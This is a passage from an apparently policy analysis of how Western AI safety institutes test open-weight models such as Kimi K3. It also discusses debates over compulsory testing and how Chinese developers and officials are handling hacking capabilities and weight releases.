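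Kimi K3 is the exception. AISI and CAISI published their results seven days after its launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They were able to do this partly because they ran only a selection of hacking tests on the version Moonshot hosted. They could not have learned in a week what novices might do with the model in a laboratory, since the Active Site trial took eight weeks. Quick tests are therefore likely to cover mainly the dangers that a computer can score, and a model could pass them while its biological risk remained unknown.

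Speed is also the main objection to making tests compulsory. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and warned of long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits (Fortune, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that a basic hacking test need not take long. But CAISI has a very small budget, and queues could form if it had to approve every capable model before release. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would shorten them. He also accepts that compulsory testing would have to include China to be effective.

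### Whether a finding has changed an open release

No developer is publicly known to have cancelled, delayed or altered an open-weight release because of an institute's finding. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the joint assessment, which may have made the release easier to defend because it placed the model well below the leading American models. OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss depended partly on a worst-case test. Outside reviewers improved that test, but OpenAI ran it and judged the result.

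Chinese developers have recently become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Alibaba launched its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. Moonshot had also filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training. Ding and Anderson link these changes to an October proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

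That explanation is plausible, but it also relies partly on timing. Moonshot announced its filtering in October and must have begun the work earlier, possibly before the ministry published its proposal. The company may have known the proposal was coming, or it may have had its own reasons for filtering. There is no public evidence that AISI's or CAISI's tests caused the change, though Chinese officials and developers can read the results too.

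DeepSeek's new policy allows more indirect influence. In December the company said it might stop publishing the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless its own analysis found a documented margin of safety, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It said it had based its limits mainly on expert judgement and "emerging international discussion", to which independent researchers and the institutes contribute. But DeepSeek will decide for itself when a model has reached a limit. Outside checks would be valuable, since an October analysis found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

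The Chinese government may affect open releases more than any Western institute does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it wants both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Western institutes cannot decide that balance for China, but they can publish tests that Chinese officials can check. Checking is easier when the benchmark is public and the announcement does not treat the result as a national victory.
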